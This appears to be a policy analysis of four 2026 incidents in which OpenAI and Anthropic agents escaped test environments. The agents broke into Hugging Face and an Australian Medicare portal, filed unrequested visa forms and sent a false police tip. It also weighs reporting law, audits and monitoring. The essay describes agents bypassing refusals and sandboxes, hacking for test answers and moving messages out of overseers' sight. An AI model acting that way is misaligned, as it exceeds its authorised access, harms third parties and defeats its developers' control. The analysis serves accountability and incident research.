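Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems or submitted things to them that nobody had asked for. In four of these cases, the affected organisation has also spoken publicly, so outsiders can compare the two accounts and work out how long each side took. All four happened during the developers' own tests, and nobody was physically hurt.

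### Four incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents running on these models got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had guessed that it might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI sells one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from the other, a research model it never intended to release.

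Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and cut it off on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that the intruders were probably OpenAI's own agents.

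The Australian case began earlier, on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent bypassed the refusal. It read non-public files and wrote to files on the system, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The non-public material was aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

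OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing old tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the intrusion, though he may not have known about it. The company reported it on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox for researchers who find security flaws.

Anthropic disclosed its two cases on 9 October. In one, an unreleased research model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then submitted the real form, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The State Department said Anthropic's agents had sent it 20 temporary visa applications. All were incomplete, and it processed none.

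In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip about seeing someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

### How long the affected organisations waited

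| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July (first entry to its production systems) | 19 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 days | 30 days | 84 days |
| Visa forms, first application | May | Late September | 8 October | About four to five months | One to two and a half weeks | 130 to 160 days |
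| Visa forms, other 19 | August | Late September | 8 October | Three to nine weeks | One to two and a half weeks | 38 to 68 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The visa dates are the least certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 August applications in 2025, which would make the longest wait more than 13 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), published on 5 December, dates them to August 2026, after the single application in May. Other coverage also gives 2026, so 2025 is probably an error.

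A smaller disagreement concerns when Anthropic notified the police in the Philadelphia case. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives the date as 8 October. The police say that they heard on 7 October and met the company the next day, which probably explains the difference. They also complained of a "two-month delay", though the delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months.

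Most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incidents. Discovery took 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia and 54 of the 84 in Australia. Legal reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so even a 72-hour deadline would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by only six days and the Australian one by 27. California's 15-day limit would not have sped up the Philadelphia notice.

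Anthropic found most of its cases by rereading transcripts, in a review that it began in July with its cybersecurity tests and later widened. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a similar way. The alert in the Hugging Face case came from live monitoring, but it concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure and came six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents. To get faster reports, a law therefore has to require developers to monitor their agents during tests and keep the transcripts, as well as set a deadline for reporting what they find.

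### What the companies said went wrong

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is by far the fullest of the four. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* explains that some of the tasks had no known solution, and the agents looked for other ways to succeed instead of giving up. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During part of that training, agents could leave one another messages on an internal system and sometimes get online, so the training may have rewarded the habits that later led to the break-in.

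The report also records several warnings that OpenAI missed or underrated:

- On or around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
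- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline, removed a password that the agents had shared, and blocked the routes they had used.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, by a different route.

The July repairs closed particular holes without addressing the organizational decisions behind the failures, and the same persistent agents went back to work with the same unsolvable tasks. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Other developers could learn a lot from the results of that review because they all have to decide who may stop a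 test and on what evidence, whereas the flaws in one software store matter mainly to its users.

After the break-in, OpenAI went much further. It removed the software store from the test environment, blocked outbound network access by default, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model. It also plans to do more automated reading of the reasoning agents write down as they work, and to make its incident response more centralised. Removing the store is a strong corrective action on the scale researchers use for hospitals, because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

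OpenAI has said much less about Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a company statement that its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". The statement describes the event but not its cause. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the incident and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts". It also offered the agencies technical information to help them fix possible vulnerabilities, which is a corrective action for the victim. The measures taken after the Hugging Face incident may help too, but an agent that has to research a question online needs internet access, so cutting it off would make the test impossible.

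For the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic pointed to a gap in the instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Adding form submissions to the list would be easy but probably a weak fix. In another test, the same model had clear instructions to stop before the final submission, yet it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The missing instruction is better described as a contributing cause. A likelier root cause is that Anthropic let a model improvise tasks on live websites without any check on its actions before they took effect. Anthropic ended that test and added a validation step for future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic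 under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic's wider corrective actions also cover the visa forms. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and it is changing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions. It also tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one. The federal guidance recommends this kind of replay, but tools built after these cases ought to catch them, and the next case may look different.

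The internet cut-off also has a gap, because it applies only to evaluations. In one of the less serious cases Anthropic reported, a model gained access to paid public data while a company researcher was using it for ordinary work.

### The visa forms, factor by factor

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more systematic way to search for causes. Its framework, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, adapts an aviation method for classifying human error. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. Contextual factors come from the particular task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding and acting. The framework treats these errors as results of the system and the context, much as an accident investigator looks for what led to a pilot's mistake.

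Anthropic did not name the agency whose real form its model submitted, and the State Department announced the 20 applications separately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats both disclosures as referring to the same episode. That is very likely right, and the analysis below assumes it.

| Factor | What is known or likely | Evidence that would settle it |
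|---|---|---|
| **System:** training and feedback data | Unknown | Records of what the research model learned from |
| **System:** learning methods | Some of Anthropic's training environments rewarded workarounds, and this model may have trained in them | The model's training history, and the same test on a model without that training |
| **System:** standing instructions | It is unclear whether they confined the model to the practice copy | The text of the instructions |
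| **System:** scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) | It let a submission to a live government site go through | The code and its settings |
| **Context:** task definition | The task became impossible once the practice copy was gone | The wording of the task, and whether it allowed the model to give up |
| **Context:** tools | The practice form was unreliable, and the browser could reach the open internet | Error logs and network permissions |
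| **Context:** information | The real form may have looked just like the copy | Both pages as the model received them |
| **Cognitive:** observation | The model may have overlooked the change of web address | Browser history |
| **Cognitive:** understanding | It may have taken the real site for part of the test | The reasoning it wrote down |
| **Cognitive:** decision-making | It looked for another form instead of stopping | The reasoning it wrote down |
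| **Cognitive:** action | It may have closed the practice copy by accident | The activity log |

A more reliable practice form would have prevented these 20 applications, but the form's failure is not the root cause, since the model could have done something similar in any other test that broke. Blocking the live internet would have prevented them regardless of the model's reasoning, so open internet access is a good candidate for the root cause. Training that rewards workarounds is another, because it could produce the same behaviour in many tasks.

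Anthropic is acting on both. The internet cut-off can only be temporary, because people buy the product partly to use the web. The training therefore matters more in the long run, but there is less public evidence about it. Causes of this kind can be hard to identify, even for the developer. Ezell and colleagues recall that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

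It would help to know how many attempts produced the 19 applications in August. Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, according to ITmedia. If there were 1,000 attempts, the model went to the real site about 2% of the time, but with only 100 the rate would be nearly a fifth, and it's hard to see how anyone reading the results could have missed that. The application in May also needs explaining, because the other 19 could have been prevented if anyone had spotted it.

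### What outsiders could confirm

Hugging Face's own records support OpenAI's account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. The State Department confirmed how many visa applications there were and that none had gone any further. Philadelphia police confirmed when the tip arrived and what happened to it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the same notification date as OpenAI and said there was no sign of a wider compromise.

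The discovery dates come from the developers themselves. OpenAI told Australia that it found the intrusion in August, and Anthropic gave the police the date of 28 September. Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, so a developer that reports late could claim to have found the problem later than it did. An inspector with a right to see the time stamps on the transcript review could check this fairly easily.

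Only the Hugging Face case had a substantial outside review. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the break-in but not the message board in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, or the repairs on 5 and 6 July. The reviewers were therefore much better placed to explain what the agents did than why nobody stopped them.

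Developers hold most of the evidence that is still missing, such as the exact instructions, the agents' written reasoning and the number of test runs. Rep. Casar's office listed similar gaps in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three earlier break-ins that the company had disclosed in July. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but it hadn't fully answered which models and what period the runs covered, or whether those three incidents were the only ones.

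Anthropic did later publish a transcript from one of the earlier cases, along with an experiment testing whether the model broke in because it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and ran the model again. The model still attacked, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so the mistaken belief can't be the whole cause. Few accident investigators can rerun an accident, but the same could be done for the visa forms, by breaking the practice copy again in a sealed environment and varying one condition at a time.

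Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without the developer's help. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports what appear to be two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts by AI agents, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national library, as well as aggressive probing of many other government sites. The researchers found these by searching public data from a web archive and a site that scans web addresses. They found no case in which an agent had obtained anything that wasn't already public. Such searches are a valuable check on underreporting, but they detect only agents that leave traces in public data.

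### Which incidents the rules would have covered

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were in force when all four incidents happened. Representative Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is not law, and the federal agencies did not publish their voluntary definition of a control incident until 16 October. The table applies each of the four tests as if it had been available when the incidents happened.

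| Incident | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Federal control incident (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** | Probably |
| Visa forms | No | No | **Doubtful** | Probably |
| Philadelphia tip | No | No | No | **Doubtful** |

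Under SB 53, whether the episode must be reported depends on the deception category, because nobody died or was injured and no catastrophe followed. OpenAI could defend either answer. When it shut down the agents' first message board, the agents found another way to leave one another messages. That looks like evasion, but they may have used whatever was available without trying to hide from OpenAI. For the category to apply, OpenAI would also have to conclude that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

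The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face incident well. But the Act's list of serious harms doesn't mention such breaches, and the model mainly responsible was never on the European market. The case for reporting the Medicare intrusion is weaker still, since the agent obtained only statistics and the portal was in Australia.

Moran's bill covers attempts to evade human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past controls that OpenAI had set up to contain them, so their actions probably qualify. The Medicare agent got past the Australian government's controls, but nothing public suggests that it tried to avoid OpenAI's. The visa model strayed from its practice form, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was evading anyone's oversight.

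The federal definition is the broadest, because it includes implicit limits and requires no outside harm. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident, and the Medicare intrusion probably is one too, since any developer would expect an agent not to break into a government portal. In both cases, it is unclear whether the actions were "significant". The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify because Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform tasks and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so the company could argue that the model stayed within its instructions. Accepting that argument would make an incident less reportable because the instructions were vague, which would be an odd result.

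So no law in force clearly required a report on any of the four incidents. This doesn't prove that the laws are too narrow, because a false tip in a spam folder hardly needs an urgent report to a state emergency office. The police needed to know about the tip, and the State Department needed to know about the incident involving its forms. A duty to notify affected organisations promptly would have helped them more than a lower threshold for reports to a regulator. The regulator could receive minor cases in a monthly batch, as NHTSA does with minor robotaxi crashes.

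### How governments responded

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees AI development and safety, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. PJ Media noted that the statement did not specify any penalty for failing to report. No federal statute generally requires such reports either, so the demand is political pressure for now. That may be enough for companies that want the administration's goodwill, but the statement does not define an incident or set a deadline in days.

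The task force held its first formal meeting the following week. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The three agencies published their voluntary practices the next day. The reporting process would be more useful if it adopted the agencies' definition of a control incident, because developers would then have one test to apply. The task force is interested in anything from a jailbreak (a user tricking a model into ignoring its rules) to a hack, while the agencies' guidance covers agents that overstep their limits unprompted. The September accord between the White House and the developers also provides for outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it doesn't create an enforceable duty.

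Developers also have reason to fear the consequences of a candid report. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the task force described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Anthropic, by contrast, said the real-world impact was minimal. "Fraudulent" normally implies an intent to deceive, and nothing published shows that Anthropic had one. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

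Hoefer points out that if a report has enough detail to prevent the next incident, plaintiffs and prosecutors can also learn from it what the company knew and when. A limited waiver for developers, modeled on the one for pilots, could protect the analysis of causes while leaving victims free to sue over the damage.

Australia set up a task force on 25 September. It is examining how far the intrusion went, why government systems failed to detect it, whether OpenAI committed a crime, and whether Australian law is suited to capable AI agents. The government caused some of the delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five days to pass OpenAI's email to the country's cybersecurity agency, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra. An official address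 for urgent incident reports, staffed around the clock, would be a cheap way to reduce such delays.

Whether OpenAI should be criminally liable is a harder question. Albanese has good reason to be angry that OpenAI spent 30 days checking facts, when a two-line warning would have let the agency look at its own logs. But the government had not noticed the intrusion, and without OpenAI's email it might never have found out. If Australia penalises the company, it should punish the late notice much more heavily than the intrusion, or the next developer to find something similar in its old transcripts may decide to keep quiet.

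## How reports can be checked when the reporters are competitors

A developer that finds an old break-in while rereading its test transcripts is often the only organisation that knows about it. If it reports the break-in, an authority has to check whether the facts and the stated cause are correct, whether the developer made the changes it promised, and whether they worked. The authority also has to check whether the developer left out other events, which is hardest because there is no report to start from.

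A company can do well on some of these and badly on others. Cruise reported its crash but left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and Microsoft disclosed the theft of its signing key but published a cause that it later had to correct. Competition makes checking harder because the engineers best able to find gaps in OpenAI's account of a failure work for Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI has good reason not to show them the details.

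### What a company gains by hiding an event

A company gains by hiding an incident when reporting it would cost more than the penalty for hiding it times the chance of discovery. Suppose a model deceives its engineers in a way that California's SB 53 requires the developer to report. The developer expects a report to cost it $5 million, mostly because a nervous customer would take a contract to a rival. It estimates a 20% chance that anyone would find out otherwise. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $200,000. Even if discovery were certain, the maximum fine would be a fifth of the cost of reporting.

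But if the story came out, the company would lose more than the fine. The nervous customer would leave anyway, others might leave because of the concealment, and investors might sue.

| What the company loses if someone finds out | Total | Expected loss at a 20% chance of discovery | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine | $1 million | $0.2 million | None |
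| The fine, and the $5 million it had hoped to save | $6 million | $1.2 million | 83% |
| The same, plus $20 million in lawsuits and customers lost because of the concealment | $26 million | $5.2 million | 19% |

These figures are invented, but SB 53's fine is too small to matter much in most realistic versions of the calculation. The FRONTIER Act's proposed fine of up to $1 million a day would matter, because if the developer hid the event for 100 days, the expected fine alone would be $20 million.

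Making honest reports cheaper also helps. California keeps these reports confidential, so the nervous customer might never hear about the event. If reporting cost only $150,000 in lawyers' time, the threat of the fine alone would give the developer enough reason to report.

The person who decides whether to report an incident may have different incentives from the company. A manager who hides an incident protects this year's launch, and may have left by the time anyone finds out. Personal penalties for false statements give that manager a reason to report honestly. American chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. A named executive could similarly certify each incident report, and confirm once a year that the company knows of no unreported incidents. Only deliberate falsehoods should be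 an offence, because no executive would sign a report on an incident whose cause was still uncertain if honest mistakes were punished.

These measures do not stop a company from choosing not to look for incidents. Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so penalties for concealment give companies more reason not to look unless the law also requires monitoring.

### Estimating the events that nobody reported

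An authority can estimate how many events are missing if it has two separate lists. Suppose companies report 40 events in a year, while victims, researchers and journalists find 25, and 10 events are on both lists. Companies therefore reported 10 of the 25 events that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all events, there were about 100:

40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different events, so about 45 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a population. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish are in the next.

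The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. But dramatic events are more likely than dull ones both to be reported and to attract outside attention, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With an overlap of 20, the formula would give only 50 events. If companies mostly report escapes inside their own test environments, where outsiders can't see them, and outsiders mostly find events that companies missed, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. An overlap of 5 would give 200 events.

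For AI developers, the estimate would probably be too low. A company has most reason to report an event when it expects someone else to reveal it, much as a pilot has most reason to write to NASA when a controller has seen the mistake. Events that outsiders cannot detect also cannot appear on the second list. The estimate is therefore better read as a very rough minimum. Even with independent lists, numbers this small give a 95% range of roughly 60 to 130.

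Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside reviewer, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. METR's request therefore led Anthropic to discover an incident before METR had read anything.

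The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found all four break-ins again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but Anthropic ran both searches and relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, so both could have overlooked the same kind of misbehaviour. The result also covers only severe cases. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip.

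### Logs and random audits

Nobody can check an agent's actions without a record of them, and the developer that keeps the record may want to change it. A log can be designed to expose such changes with little computation. Each entry carries a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so editing or deleting an entry changes every code after it. If the developer gives an outsider the latest code each day, the outsider can tell if the developer later rewrites the earlier part of the log. The outsider can't learn the log's contents from the codes, so sharing them doesn't expose trade secrets.

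This protects only what the log captured, and coverage can be incomplete. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI may have logged the rest, but its monitors did not cover it. METR also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. An authority should therefore ask what share of agent activity a company logs and monitors, and how long it keeps the records.

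Auditors could then sample the events that the company's own staff or software had already flagged, and check whether the company should have reported each one. If they examine a fifth of these events each year and the company can't predict which, a flagged event that the company hid has at least a 20% chance of discovery. Sampling all transcripts at random would be nearly useless for finding serious incidents. If each of Anthropic's four break-ins had left a single transcript among the 481 million, an auditor who read a million at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one.

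Auditors could test a company's search for incidents by planting invented ones in its records. If they plant 20 and the company finds 15, its search probably misses about a quarter of similar incidents. The planted transcripts would have to be realistic, since an AI reviewer might recognise a crude fake.

Audits are also well suited to checking corrective actions. An auditor can return after six months, confirm that the company made the change, and replay the original failure against the new controls. The flaws found in OpenAI's monitoring system show why this check is needed. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers who found the flaws had not verified the repairs.

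### Victims and whistleblowers

Outsiders affected by an incident have their own logs and no interest in making the developer look good. Hugging Face's records were valuable for both reasons. Other organisations that test a developer's models can also help, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it published its own report of an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. But an agent that misbehaves only inside the company has no outside victim, and the Medicare case shows that a victim may not notice an intrusion.

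On paper, the EU's Code of Practice makes good use of this source. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report them. These reports go to the company, but if the AI Office received copies, it would have the second list that the estimate above requires.

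Whistleblowers can reveal things that logs usually don't record, such as a meeting at which managers agreed to call an escape a routine test failure. They are probably the only good source on why a company didn't report something. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation but does not reward them. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who expose securities fraud 10% to 30% of the money collected when the sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar share of SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer risking a career and company shares. An authority can't rely on whistleblowers anyway, because when nobody comes forward, it can't tell whether there was anything to reveal.

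### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the dangers of its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. METR reviewed this part of the report in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led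 them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers could test whether the argument followed from the evidence and whether the public version fairly represented the private one. They could not confirm that the evidence was accurate or complete, because they worked only from the company's internal report. If staff had left an incident out of that report, Jurkovic and colleagues would have had no way of knowing.

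Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. Even an unused veto can mislead readers, because they see only the reviews that a company allowed.

METR had much better access for its next review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

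That right is useful, but it does not let anyone else repeat the analysis. In a related study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR could not give its more detailed estimates because of redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot judge the redactions themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

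In mid-October Anthropic announced a separate arrangement, under which six METR employees work inside the company, using its hardware and office space, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about incidents, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators start at the lowest of three levels of access, where they carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

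Unlike METR, resident inspectors at nuclear plants have a legal right to be there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal ties to the company. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

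The objection about authority is the strongest of these. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, and METR could keep staff away from cases involving their friends, but neither step would help if Anthropic withdrew access after an embarrassing finding. METR's criticisms suggest that it has not simply deferred to Anthropic, but it is harder to know whether it would be as frank about something that could end the arrangement.

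Investigating a single incident requires different access from assessing a company's general risk. A July 2026 proposal by METR, summarised on its website, sets out what outside investigators should answer after an agent acts against human intent, what access they might need, and how they should share their findings. To test a stated cause, investigators need to rerun the agent under changed conditions, as Anthropic did when it edited a transcript to make clear that the systems were real. They also need to choose which dates to examine. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face review to a one-week period, which excluded the earlier warnings.

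The company should have no say over how the findings are presented either. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on Hugging Face and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions had not changed. That may well be true, but emphasis can affect which of several causes readers take to be the root cause.

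### The White House accord's auditors

Under an accord they signed with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

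Auditors could check much of what an incident report leaves uncertain. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, so they could ask why a monitor missed an escape and whether the repair worked. But The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord includes no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no detailed standard for the tests. Without such a standard, two auditors could examine different things and both report that the controls worked.

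Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting and other services, and Andersen kept approving its accounts. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a better arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some factories in Gujarat, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their pollution readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered, but an AI authority could easily adopt all the changes together.

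METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But developers give it access and tokens (credit for using their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It would lose these if a developer stopped cooperating, but that would hurt it much less than losing a major client would hurt an audit firm.

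*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the findings go to the committee of directors. This usefully gets bad news past the managers responsible for it. None of the published commitments requires a company to show the findings to the government, the public or another developer. Directors also have a duty to the company, so they may decide to keep a damaging finding private.

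How much auditors may publish is still being negotiated. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes Anthropic and OpenAI seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators as late as 5 October. Anthropic then appeared to soften its position, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts but said it redacts confidential information.

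Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells this kind of assessment, so she would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the question is fair. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The accord has no equivalent, and the least demanding auditor could well win the most business.

### Sharing between six companies

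A developer's rivals could use its account of a failure to prevent failures of their own, but also to win its customers or copy its methods. The Frontier Model Forum has tried to deal with this through a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the arrangement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

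Under the agreement, members share three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as a group trying to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including better tests, monitoring and incident response. Control incidents are not a separate category, though an agent's escape might count as a weakness or as evidence of a dangerous capability. The published terms do not require members to share a root cause.

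The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results promising and says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no examples or counts, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their own most embarrassing failures or mainly news about attackers.

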